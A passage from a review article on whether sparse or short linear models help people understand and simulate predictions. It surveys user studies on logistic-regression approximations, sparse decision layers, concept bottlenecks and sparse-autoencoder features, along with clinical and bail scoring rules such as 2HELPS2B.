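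Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the logistic curve with a straight line. If s is the weighted sum, the risk becomes 0.5 + s/5.2, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. They prove that this is the closest approximation to the curve, in squared error, made of three straight pieces. The weight of 1.61 now adds 1.61/5.2 = 0.31 to the risk, so someone at 0.10 moves to 0.41, and someone at 0.25 moves to 0.56.

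They tested the two versions on 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan. In each of six scenarios, participants saw the weights of a two-feature logistic model and of its straight-line version, along with an input and both outputs. The researchers then changed one feature and asked whether each output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much. For the size of the change in output, participants could choose 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know".

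The straight line raised the share of correct answers about direction by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Direction is easy with either version, because it depends only on the sign of the weight and whether the feature went up or down. The straight line raised the share of correct answers about the size of the change by 23 to 50 points. With the logistic model, "don't know" was the most common response and the correct answer was the least common.

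Both versions used the same two features, so the number of features can't explain this gap. Having only two features evidently didn't make the model easy to use when its weights were on an unfamiliar scale. But the researchers didn't tell the experts what kind of model either version was, so the experiment doesn't show that experts can't calculate with a logistic regression. Participants had to infer the pattern from three practice scenarios, and a straight line is easier to infer than a curve. The result applies best to someone who receives a list of weights without the formula.

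Although participants performed better with the straight-line model, most said neither model was easier. Thirteen said the straight-line model was easier, and one said the logistic model was.

Using the straight line makes the probabilities less accurate but hardly affects ranking. On public data about loans and bankruptcies, the AUC of logistic regression was practically unchanged, because the line keeps cases in the same order except for ties at 0 and 1. However, any risk below about 7% becomes 0 and any risk above about 93% becomes 1, so a bank could no longer distinguish a risk of 97% from one of 99.99%. A printed table of risks, like those that come with RiskSLIM and FasterRisk scores, also spares people the conversion, without changing the model.

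### Weights drawn as a chart

Many tools show a model's weights as a chart instead of a list of numbers. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) studied how long people need to read such charts and what they can do with them. Its models predicted house prices in Boston, and because a price is a quantity, they avoided the log-odds problem.

One of their models was a sparse linear model, drawn as a "lollipop chart" in which the position of each dot shows a feature's weight. Another was a generalised additive model, which also adds up one contribution per feature but lets each contribution follow a curve. For example, the price might rise slowly with the first few rooms and steeply after that. This model's chart has a separate line graph for each feature. The researchers' own method, COGAM, keeps a few of the curves and puts the other features it uses in a lollipop chart.

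In a preliminary experiment, 305 people each studied one of 27 charts with 4, 8 or 12 features. The researchers fitted a linear model to the logarithm of the reading time, in which each weight drawn as a lollipop added 0.049. If these are natural logarithms, each additional lollipop made people take about 5% longer, and a chart with 12 took about 48% longer than one with four. A straight-line relationship drawn as its own graph added about 7%. Using fewer features therefore saves reading time, although the fitted model explained only about a third of the variation between readings.

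In the main experiment, about 400 people each studied one of the three explanations, knowing that it would disappear. They then tried to reproduce parts of it from memory. Those with the sparse linear model or COGAM read faster and remembered more than those with the additive model.

The order reversed when participants got the chart back and had to estimate how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another. The researchers compared each estimate with the change predicted by the model shown. Errors were largest for the sparse linear model, smaller for COGAM and smallest for the additive model (p < 0.0001).

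This is surprising because a linear model requires only one multiplication. But people can use a curve without multiplying, by reading its height at both values and subtracting. One participant with a COGAM chart complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math", and another found the negative weights confusing.

The result may therefore be due more to the display than to the model. The researchers could have drawn the sparse linear model as straight-line graphs and let people read the answers from them, but the experiment didn't include that combination. Its participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey passed the entry test. Abdul and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which explanation people found easiest to understand, so that result can't settle the question.

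The shape of a curve also affects the effort of reading it. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024), 57 people rated how much mental effort 144 line graphs from additive models required. The number of peaks and troughs in a graph explained 86% of the variance in its average rating. A count of features would not capture this, because a smooth curve and a jagged one each count as one feature. But ratings of effort may not predict performance. In the main COGAM experiment, participants reported about the same mental effort for all three explanations, even though their reading times and errors differed.

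### Guessing a text model's output and changing it

A linear model of text usually has a feature for every word in its vocabulary, so even a short document involves dozens of weights. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could learn how such a model works by seeing its weights on example texts. The model was a logistic regression that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. It was right 88% of the time, compared with about 60% for people, so participants could not work out its output well just by judging the reviews themselves.

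Each participant spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, they first guessed the model's answer, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that answer. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. The rules allowed them to rephrase the text or change irrelevant details, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not to change the writer's opinion of the hotel. During training, one group of 25 people saw words highlighted by weight after they guessed. A control group saw no highlights, and neither group saw any during the test.

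| Logistic regression | No highlights | Weights highlighted in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the model's answer | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Training: answers reversed by editing | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Training: average reduction in confidence | 8.0 points | 21.3 points |
| Test: answers reversed by editing | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Test: average reduction in confidence | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

Seeing the weights did not significantly improve people's guesses about the model's output, and both groups were barely better than chance. The weights did help people change the model's answer while they were visible, but only a small advantage remained once the highlights were removed. Arora and colleagues describe the difference of about three points in confidence as significant at the 5% level, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level. In the test, people reversed about as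 many of the model's answers whether or not they had seen the weights in training.

To guess the model's output, a person has to combine the effects of all the words in a review, including many small effects that point in opposite directions. They can lower the model's confidence by recognising and replacing just a few words with large weights, so a person can know something useful about a model without being able to guess its output.

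The researchers got stronger results with a neural network called BERT. They trained a linear model to imitate BERT's answers and highlighted words according to the linear model's weights. One group also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. When tested without either aid, this group reversed 31.6% of BERT's answers, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanation. The group that had seen only the highlights reversed 21.3%, which was not a significant improvement at the 5% level.

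This is some of the best evidence that people can learn and use a short list of large weights. But the list summarized a longer model, and it didn't help people guess BERT's answers. People who saw the list were right 55.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for people without an explanation. The researchers didn't give anyone a text model that used only 40 words, so the experiment can't show whether people could have simulated one.

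### Time pressure

Short explanations should help most when people don't have time to work through long ones. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) examined this idea first with simulated users and then with real people. Each explanation gave the features' weights for a particular case. A "faithful" explanation reproduced the system's behavior for similar cases as closely as possible. A "sparse" one did the same with some weights set to zero. In one example, the faithful explanation had four non-zero weights and the sparse one had two.

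The simulated users were small decision trees trained to perform the task. Unlimited users received the sum of all the features times their weights. Limited users, which represented people with little time or attention, received the same sum for only the two features with the largest weights. When predicting the system's output, the unlimited users did equally well with sparse explanations and faithful ones, while the limited users did best with sparse ones.

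The results for real people are much less clear. Participants predicted whether imaginary aliens were healthy, some against a timer. Each combination of task and explanation had only about ten people. Participants without the timer showed no sign of a difference between sparse and faithful explanations, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. With the timer, none of the differences predicted by the simulation was significant across all participants.

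Nofshin and colleagues report that sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure (p < 0.01), but this seems to apply only to the better-scoring half of each group, or about five people per group. Choosing people by their scores after the test makes the comparison weak evidence. The researchers had a reason to look at the better half separately, because some participants scored almost 30 out of 30 while others scored around 15, about what guessing would give. The researchers had not told participants how to combine the weights, so each person had to work out a method from ten examples.

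Sparse explanations were clearly worse in another task, where participants had to say whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait to diagnose an alien. The trait's influence was often small, with a weight of about 0.05, so a sparse explanation could leave it out. People did significantly better with faithful explanations than with any other kind. The same problem arises when checking a model for discrimination, since an explanation that shows only the main influences can omit a small but improper one.

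Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, also used aliens, but with sets of logical rules instead of weights. They varied the number of rules from two to ten and told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Each additional rule added about one second to the time people took, and each additional intermediate concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The experiments had two settings, medicine and food, and the number of rules had a significant effect on time in only one of them. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one.

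People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the researchers defined a concept separately than when they wrote it out in each rule. Combining several features under one name can therefore make a model harder to use, at least when the name is new to the reader.

Complexity probably affected people's time rather than their errors because they were told to be accurate. When Lage and colleagues ran pilot tests that told people to answer quickly or put them under time pressure, people preferred to guess rather than risk not answering. With a strict time limit, a longer model might well have caused more errors.

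### How the designs affect the results

| Experiment | Answer required | Explanation visible when answering | Participants analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Yes or no | Yes | 930 of 1,000 |
| Dervovic and colleagues | Direction and size of a change | Yes | 36 of 46 |
| Abdul and colleagues, main experiment | Size of a change | Yes, except in the memory tasks | 398 of 1,858 |
| Arora and colleagues | Genuine or fake | No | 173, chosen by a recruitment test |
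| Nofshin and colleagues | One of two options | Yes | 156 of 287 |
| Lage and colleagues | A food or medicine, or yes or no | Yes | 367 of 900 |

Logistic regression may have looked reasonably interpretable to Slack and colleagues but not to Dervovic and colleagues because the two studies asked participants for different answers. Participants in the first study needed only the sign of a total, while those in the second had to estimate a change in probability. A bank customer who wants to know whether a loan will be approved needs the first kind of answer, and one who wants to know how much a smaller debt would lower the risk score needs the second.

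The error rates are hard to compare because the participants were screened differently. Lage and colleagues excluded the more than half of their recruits who failed the practice questions. Those who remained already knew how to apply the rules, so a longer set mostly slowed them down. Slack and colleagues screened only for the ability to add, and many of their participants seem to have been unable to do the calculation, whatever its length. The finding that longer rule sets did not affect accuracy therefore applies to people who have learned the procedure and have enough time.

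The display can also make the same kind of question easier or harder. Slack and colleagues' participants recalculated the output after a change to one feature faster than they had first calculated it, because their earlier work was still on the screen. In the experiment with rules, participants took about 9 to 21 seconds longer on questions about a changed input than on simulation, and they made more errors. They had to decide whether a recommendation would become right or wrong after the change, which could mean applying the rules twice. In the COGAM experiment, people with the additive model could read the answer from a graph, while those with the sparse linear model had to multiply.

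Few of these experiments varied the number of features in a linear model. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend in accuracy between two and five features, and Abdul and colleagues measured a steady increase in reading time between four and 12. The clearest evidence that fewer features make simulation more accurate still comes from the apartment experiments, in which people estimated a price without a form to guide them. When a form breaks the calculation into short steps, extra features may add time without making any single step harder.

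## Experiments with sparse linear layers over learned features

In the experiments described so far, people could read the value of each feature, even if they struggled to combine the values. The features in a neural network's decision layer are harder to use because they have no names, and a person looking at a photograph has to judge how strongly each one responds to it. Making the decision layer sparse leaves fewer features to consider but doesn't make any of them clearer.

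### Refitting the decision layer

Wong and colleagues divide a trained network into the layers that compute its features and the linear layer that combines them. They keep the features, standardise their values and refit the linear layer with the elastic net, using a tenth of the training cases to choose one classifier from the regularisation path. For ImageNet, this reduced the number of features per category from 2,048 to about 20, with a small loss of accuracy. The original "dense" layer and the new sparse one use the same features and differ only in their weights.

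Wong and colleagues use two existing techniques to show people what a feature responds to. Feature visualisation adjusts the pixels of an image until the feature responds as strongly as possible. LIME finds which parts of a real image, or which words of a real sentence, most affect the response. For text, they average each word's effect over many sentences and show the 30 words with the strongest effects in a word cloud.

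### Whether the top features summarise the model

A simpler way to get a short explanation is to keep the dense layer unchanged and show only its largest weights. Lenders do something similar when they give an applicant the principal reasons for a decision. Wong and colleagues tested such summaries by deleting all but the largest weights and then measuring the model's accuracy.

| Task | Weights kept | Dense layer: all | Dense layer: top only | Sparse layer: all | Sparse layer: top only |
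|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 per category | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained network | 10 per category | 61.23% | 28.99% | 59.99% | 45.82% |
| Ten types of scene | 10 per category | 83.30% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 77.40% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 5 | 91.51% | 53.10% | 90.37% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33% | 55.35% | 82.47% | 82.33% |

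On ImageNet, using only the top ten features kept most of the sparse layer's accuracy but lost about a fifth of the dense layer's. The gap was much larger when classifying the sentiment of sentences. Five features preserved all of the sparse layer's accuracy, while the dense layer's top five did little better than guessing. The dense layer's remaining features reached 91.28% accuracy on their own, so a reader would learn almost nothing about how it classifies sentences from a list of its five largest weights.

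The dense layer doesn't always do worse. On scenes, its top ten features lost no accuracy and beat the whole sparse layer. For severely toxic comments, the sparse layer's top five features scored 50%, which is chance.

A score of exactly 50% on a balanced test usually means that the model gave every comment the same answer. Deleting weights shifts a model's average total, which can put nearly all the totals on one side of the cutoff unless someone readjusts the intercept. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from a misplaced cutoff rather than from uninformative features. Still, the deleted weights were affecting the original model's answers.

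### Guessing which photograph the model prefers

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could work out what a decision layer responds to. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw pictures of five features that the layer used for one ImageNet category, each with its weight rescaled to between 0 and 100. Without being told the category, they chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph with the highest model probability for that category. The study had 1,000 tasks for each layer, across 100 categories. Five workers received each task, and the researchers combined their answers in a confidence-weighted vote.

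People chose correctly in 63.02% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.33%. They still did better with the sparse layer, by 57.33% to 30.64%, when the correct photograph came from a different category, so they weren't just recognising the object. This is the largest benefit of sparsity in any simulation experiment discussed here, but several features of the design affect how to interpret it.

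The sparse layer in this study used about 39 features per category, so five features were 13% of the total, compared with 0.2% of the dense layer's 2,048. The researchers drew the five at random from features with at least 5% of the largest weight, which narrows the difference, but the dense layer probably still had a much larger pool. The result shows that a small sample reveals more about a sparse layer than about a dense one. It doesn't show how people would do with the dense layer's five largest weights, or with all 39 features of the sparse layer.

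The photographs also differed between the two layers because the researchers ranked the test images separately by each layer's probabilities. From each ranking, they took one image from the top 0.01%, one from just below the top 1% and one from lower down. They did this to make the tasks equally difficult, but choosing among three photographs ranked so far apart is much easier than predicting which of 1,000 categories the model will name.

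Feature visualisations depend on how the network was trained. Wong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network because those of ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. Both layers used this network, so the choice of network can't by itself explain the gap between them. But people might do worse than 63% with an ordinary network, whose features would look less familiar.

### Finding biases and errors

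The strongest evidence that sparse layers help with debugging comes from two classifiers of toxic comments, both versions of the language model BERT. The first, Toxic-BERT, was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that indicated toxicity in its sparse layer, but only 7.5% of those for the ten largest features in its dense layer. Someone reading the dense layer's word clouds could easily have missed the bias.

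The second, Debiased-BERT, had been trained to remove this bias. Its sparse layer no longer used identity words as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicated a comment was *not* toxic. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the model had classified correctly. With the sparse layer, 74.4% of the answers changed to non-toxic. With the original dense layer, the model classified 62.2% of the same altered sentences as non-toxic. The fault found by reading the sparse layer was therefore also present in the original model.

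They also used the word clouds to change a model's judgment of a sentence. They picked a feature that a word in the sentence activated, then replaced that word with one that pushed the feature the other way, such as changing "likable" to "irritating". This reversed the model's judgment 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% of the time with the dense layer.

The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs that activated the same feature and asked what the photographs had in common. The workers found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Some of the patterns were in the background, such as a chain-link fence behind a ballplayer, and adding a fence to other photographs could make the model classify them as showing a ballplayer.

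More than 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet could each be corrected by setting a single feature to zero. In a test with the adversarially trained network, workers said that the feature responsible for an error matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. This suggests that people can often see why the model went wrong. But the researchers had already identified the feature for them, and the test had no dense layer for comparison.

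### How many concepts people can handle

A concept bottleneck model avoids unnamed features by using concepts named in advance. Its first part scores each image on these concepts, such as "blue head" or "short stout bill", and a linear layer combines the scores to predict the species of bird. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in the training images. Later ones use a language model to list likely concepts and a model trained on images and text to score each image on them.

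Other methods explain an existing network by fitting a linear model that predicts its output from named concepts. One explanation of why a network labelled a photograph as a bedroom added 4.2 for a bed, subtracted 1.5 for a coffee table, and included 35 more concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people could use in such explanations.

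They recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk and gave them explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each photograph, participants ticked the concepts they could see, while the interface added up the weights for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the network would predict. A fourth group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
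|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the network's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of what was in the photograph. They spent about 1.4 seconds on each concept when there were 32, compared with 2.2 seconds when there were eight. Yet their predictions hardly changed. For the concept groups, these percentages count the scene with the highest total as the prediction, so arithmetic errors couldn't affect them. Missing a few concepts may also matter less when the sum includes many. The experiment suggests that a longer list mainly makes people slower and less attentive, at least when a computer does the adding.

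Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, but this limit rests partly on what participants preferred. Participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after being told how often each explanation matched the network's output. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Nobody had to predict the network's output using 64 concepts, so the experiment can't show that performance falls beyond 32. The researchers also used only photographs for which someone who applied the explanation perfectly would have got the right answer.

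They raise another problem that a shorter list of concepts can't solve. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, those objects should be easier to learn than bathrooms. But when they trained simple classifiers on a network's features, all five of the main concepts in an explanation of "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the network may not be using those concepts. Explanations also depended on which labelled images were used to produce them. For a hockey arena, one collection of images produced the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while another produced plaything and road.

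### Limiting the number of effective concepts

In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) propose limiting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per category. They recommend five, which a person can check without much effort. To reach five, they use Wong and colleagues' solver and then delete the smallest remaining weights.

Their main reason is that a concept model can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless. Suppose a network has two features, x₁ and x₂, and we use x₁ + x₂ as the score for "blue head" and x₁ − x₂ as the score for "short bill". Half the sum of the scores is x₁ and half their difference is x₂, so a linear layer over the scores can reproduce any linear model of the original features, whatever we call the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the same holds on average for d features and at least d random mixtures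 of them. With k < d mixtures, their bound on the squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained concept models to distinguish 100 ImageNet categories, using random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the concepts. Both models were more than 85% accurate. When they added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, switching from relevant concepts to random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to around 60%. So even this model can get a lot of information from concepts whose names mean nothing.

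Limiting the number of concepts makes meaningless ones less useful, but not always by much. With five concepts per category on ImageNet, Srivastava and colleagues' model was 59.74% accurate, while one with random concepts was 18.04% accurate. On photographs of 200 bird species, however, random concepts gave 68.91% accuracy with one of the networks they tested, compared with 75.79% for their own model and 53.51% for an earlier method with sensible names. A model that uses a short list of named concepts can thus be accurate even if the names are wrong.

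Srivastava and colleagues also repeated the test of top features on the bird data. Keeping only the five largest weights for each species changed 0.12% of their model's decisions, compared with 49% to 98% for three earlier models that didn't limit the number of concepts. Their model's low rate was almost guaranteed, because it already used about five concepts per species. The earlier models' high rates are more informative, because they mean that a list of the top five concepts would have misdescribed many of those models' decisions.

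### Linear models over sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can also look for features that already correspond to single ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's internal activity from a large set of new features. *Position* (2025), which argues for using these features to discover unknown concepts, describes a version with an ℓ1 penalty on the features' values. The penalty is used because a collection of texts covers many concepts but a single sentence contains only a few. *Position* calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

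This kind of sparsity applies to the values of the features, not to the weights of a model that uses them. A sentence may activate only a few dozen features while a classifier has nonzero weights on thousands. To get a model that uses few features, we need to limit the number of nonzero weights separately.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained sparse linear classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They ran each text through the language model Gemma 2 9B and converted the model's internal activity into autoencoder features. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts and fitted a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty.

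Models with more features had a higher AUC. When the best method for each task was chosen on validation data, adding the autoencoder models to a set of standard methods slightly lowered average performance. The autoencoder models also gave no consistent advantage on these tasks when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Their features may still be easier to read.

Descriptions of the features helped the researchers find some poor ones. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but the test sentences were in other languages. A language model described each of the top eight features, and another ranked them by relevance, with "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the test AUC by 0.024. The same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a second task, but the paper is inconsistent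 about whether performance rose or fell on a third.

Machine-written descriptions like these are imperfect. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) automatically tested whether a description is good enough to identify the sentences that activate a feature. The median accuracy was 0.75, and descriptions were generally better for more specific features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that lets people check a feature themselves. It shows text that activates the feature, lets users enter their own, and shows which categories the classifier confuses when the feature is active.

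### Whether people can locate and name the features

The best evidence on whether people understand such features comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six image models, and a linear classifier to measure how much each feature mattered. They showed participants a synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active. In one experiment, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

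A location score of 50% corresponds to random clicking. The models' median scores ranged from 71% to 86%, so people could usually find the features. Colin, Oliver and Serre report the same scores in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* and explain that the features tested were the three most important for the model's prediction on each image. People were therefore judging features that would matter in a short explanation.

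The researchers scored the descriptions with CLIP, a model trained on images and text, by measuring how similar each one was to the relevant parts of the nine photographs. A description of one feature paired with photographs of another scored about 0.19, and scores didn't go much above 0.35. The models' median scores were between 0.253 and 0.274, so people's descriptions were clearly better than chance but far from the top of the range. CLIP may give a low score to an accurate but unusual description.

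People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, but they were worst at locating them and second worst at naming them. Asking people whether they understand the features of a model that relies on few of them could therefore give the wrong answer.

Features were easier to locate and name in models where they were active in small areas of an image rather than spread across it. The correlation across the six models was 0.91 for location and 0.99 for naming. With only six models, other differences between them could explain these correlations. More accurate models were not clearly easier or harder to understand. The researchers conclude that general-purpose models are less interpretable than models trained only to classify labelled images. However, the smaller of the two labelled-image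 models scored 80.3% on location, barely ahead of two general-purpose models at 80% and 79.7%.

### A few obscure features or many clear ones

None of these experiments varied the number of features and their clarity separately, but a simple calculation suggests that clarity can matter more. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when more than half of its features are present, and each feature is independently present half the time. A person judges whether each feature is present, and a computer applies the model's rule to those judgments. With three obscure features, each judged correctly 60% of the time, the final answer matches the model's 58% of the time. With three clear features, each judged correctly 80% of the time, it matches 75% of the time, and with 31 features that clear, it matches 71% of the time. In this example, adding 28 features lowers the match rate less than making the features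 obscure.

The calculation leaves out the time it takes to check 31 features and the mistakes people would make if they added up the weights themselves. It also treats people's accuracy as constant as the list grows, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants recognised fewer concepts when the lists were longer. A long list of clear features is therefore most useful when people have time and a computer does the arithmetic.

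The choice between clearer features and fewer features can arise in practice, as Wong and colleagues' two networks show. The adversarially trained network had features that were easier to visualise, but its sparse layer in the human study used about 39 per category, roughly twice as many as the ordinary network's. Its top ten features also preserved less of its accuracy than the ordinary network's did. Wong and colleagues tested how well people could simulate the adversarially trained network but not the ordinary one, so a further experiment could compare the two.

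A short list of features does little to help people find flaws if they can't tell what the features mean. The researchers noticed the problem with Debiased-BERT because its word clouds contained the names of religions and nationalities. If the same few features had been shown only as numbered columns, the layer would have been just as sparse, but the reader would have had no reason to try adding "christianity" to a toxic sentence.

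## Short linear scores in practice and the models people prefer

Short scores built from things that specialists already look for avoid the problem of nameless features. Doctors have long used such scores, including CHADS2, which guides the treatment of an irregular heartbeat by giving points for heart failure, high blood pressure, age over 75, diabetes and an earlier stroke. Its use shows that people will adopt a short linear model, but doesn't show whether they adopt it because it is short.

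### A seizure score for hospital patients

Some hospital patients have seizures with no visible signs. Doctors can detect these seizures only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Long recordings take a lot of staff time and equipment. Struck, Ustun and colleagues presented 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates the risk of a seizure from six features, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017). They used RiskSLIM to fit the score to the 5,427 recordings that Ustun and Rudin used to compare scores of different lengths.

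| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 hertz | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| Lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity or bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| "Plus" features (rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a pattern) | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

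The name is a mnemonic for the table, from "2H" for 2 hertz to "2B" for the two points given to brief discharges. A patient with lateralised periodic discharges and a recent episode of arm twitching scores 2, which means a 27% risk.

Someone has to recognise the patterns in the recording before adding the points, which is easy. The third row alone covers three patterns, which the researchers combined because they carry similar risks and rarely occur together. Everyone who entered data for the study had to complete a training module and pass an exam. The number of rows is therefore a poor measure of how much a user needs to know.

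As in Ustun and Rudin's comparison, the six-feature score, 2HELPS2B, lost little accuracy. Its AUC was 0.819, against 0.837 for an unrounded penalised regression with 21 features. A penalised regression held to the same limits as 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.821, but its predicted risks were off by 8.9% on average, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B.

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals. The AUC was 0.804 and the average error in the predicted risks was 4.0%, within the 5% limit the researchers considered necessary for clinical use.

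| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Actual risk, original data | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Actual risk, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

This is a good result because seizures were much more common among the new patients (22%) than in the original recordings (13%). The score underestimates the risk at 2 points by the same amount in both datasets, so the error is probably not due to chance.

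The researchers also calculated the score from only the first hour of each recording. They recommended stopping after that hour if the score is 0, continuing to 12 hours if it is 1, and recording for at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more. About 40% of patients scored 0, and 3.1% of those had a seizure in the next 72 hours. All the scores came from old medical records, so this study shows that the score predicts seizures well but doesn't show whether doctors follow it.

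In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the score to routine recordings, most only 20 to 30 minutes long, at a hospital in Taiwan. The share of patients who had a seizure within 24 hours rose from 12% at a score of 1 to 100% at 4 or more, although only five recordings scored that high.

### What happened when doctors used it

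Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, introduced 2HELPS2B at three hospital campuses in Texas. From January 2025, the specialists who read EEGs could use a shortcut in the electronic records to add the score, the risk and the recommended recording time to their reports. They also received training and reminders. The table covers patients who scored 2 or less and had no seizure during the recording.

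| Score | Average recording before | Average recording after | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5% reduction in recording time, which matches the fall from December, the highest month, to February, the lowest. Comparing all the patients in the table before and after January gives a reduction of about 15%, or 19% after adjusting for the later patients' higher scores. The study had no control group, and only 45 patients in the table came from before the change, so some of the reduction could have other causes.

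Doctors did not follow the score closely. Patients with a score of 0 still had recordings 16 times as long as recommended. Some of the extra recording may have been sensible. Most of the low-risk patients with recordings longer than 24 hours were in intensive care after a cardiac arrest, and doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge their chances of recovery, which the score does not cover.

We can't tell from the study whether having only six features made doctors more willing to use the score, because the teaching, the reminders and the shortcut were all introduced at the same time. Many of the doctors who ordered the recordings had little EEG training. They needed the report to give them a risk and a number of hours, which a 21-feature model could also have supplied. Familiarity with CHADS2 may have helped too, because Struck and colleagues designed 2HELPS2B to resemble it. Doctors also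 don't have to memorise the score, because MDCalc has an online calculator for it, *2HELPS2B Score*.

A doctor can remember a short score, recalculate it from the recording, and see which finding raised the risk. Researchers could test whether the number of features affects adoption by randomly assigning hospitals to a six-feature or a 21-feature score and giving both groups the same training, calculator and form of recommendation.

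### A two-feature rule for bail

In many US courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant without payment or to set bail, which many defendants can't afford. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, created a score for the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date. They fitted a logistic regression, scaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them.

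| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Suppose judges release everyone who scores below 10.5. A 22-year-old who has missed one court date scores 12 and must post bail, while a 35-year-old with the same record scores 8 and is released without bail until trial.

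Using 165,000 past cases of nonviolent offences, Jung and colleagues estimated that this rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with the 69% that judges released. The share who missed court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, did almost exactly as well with 64 features.

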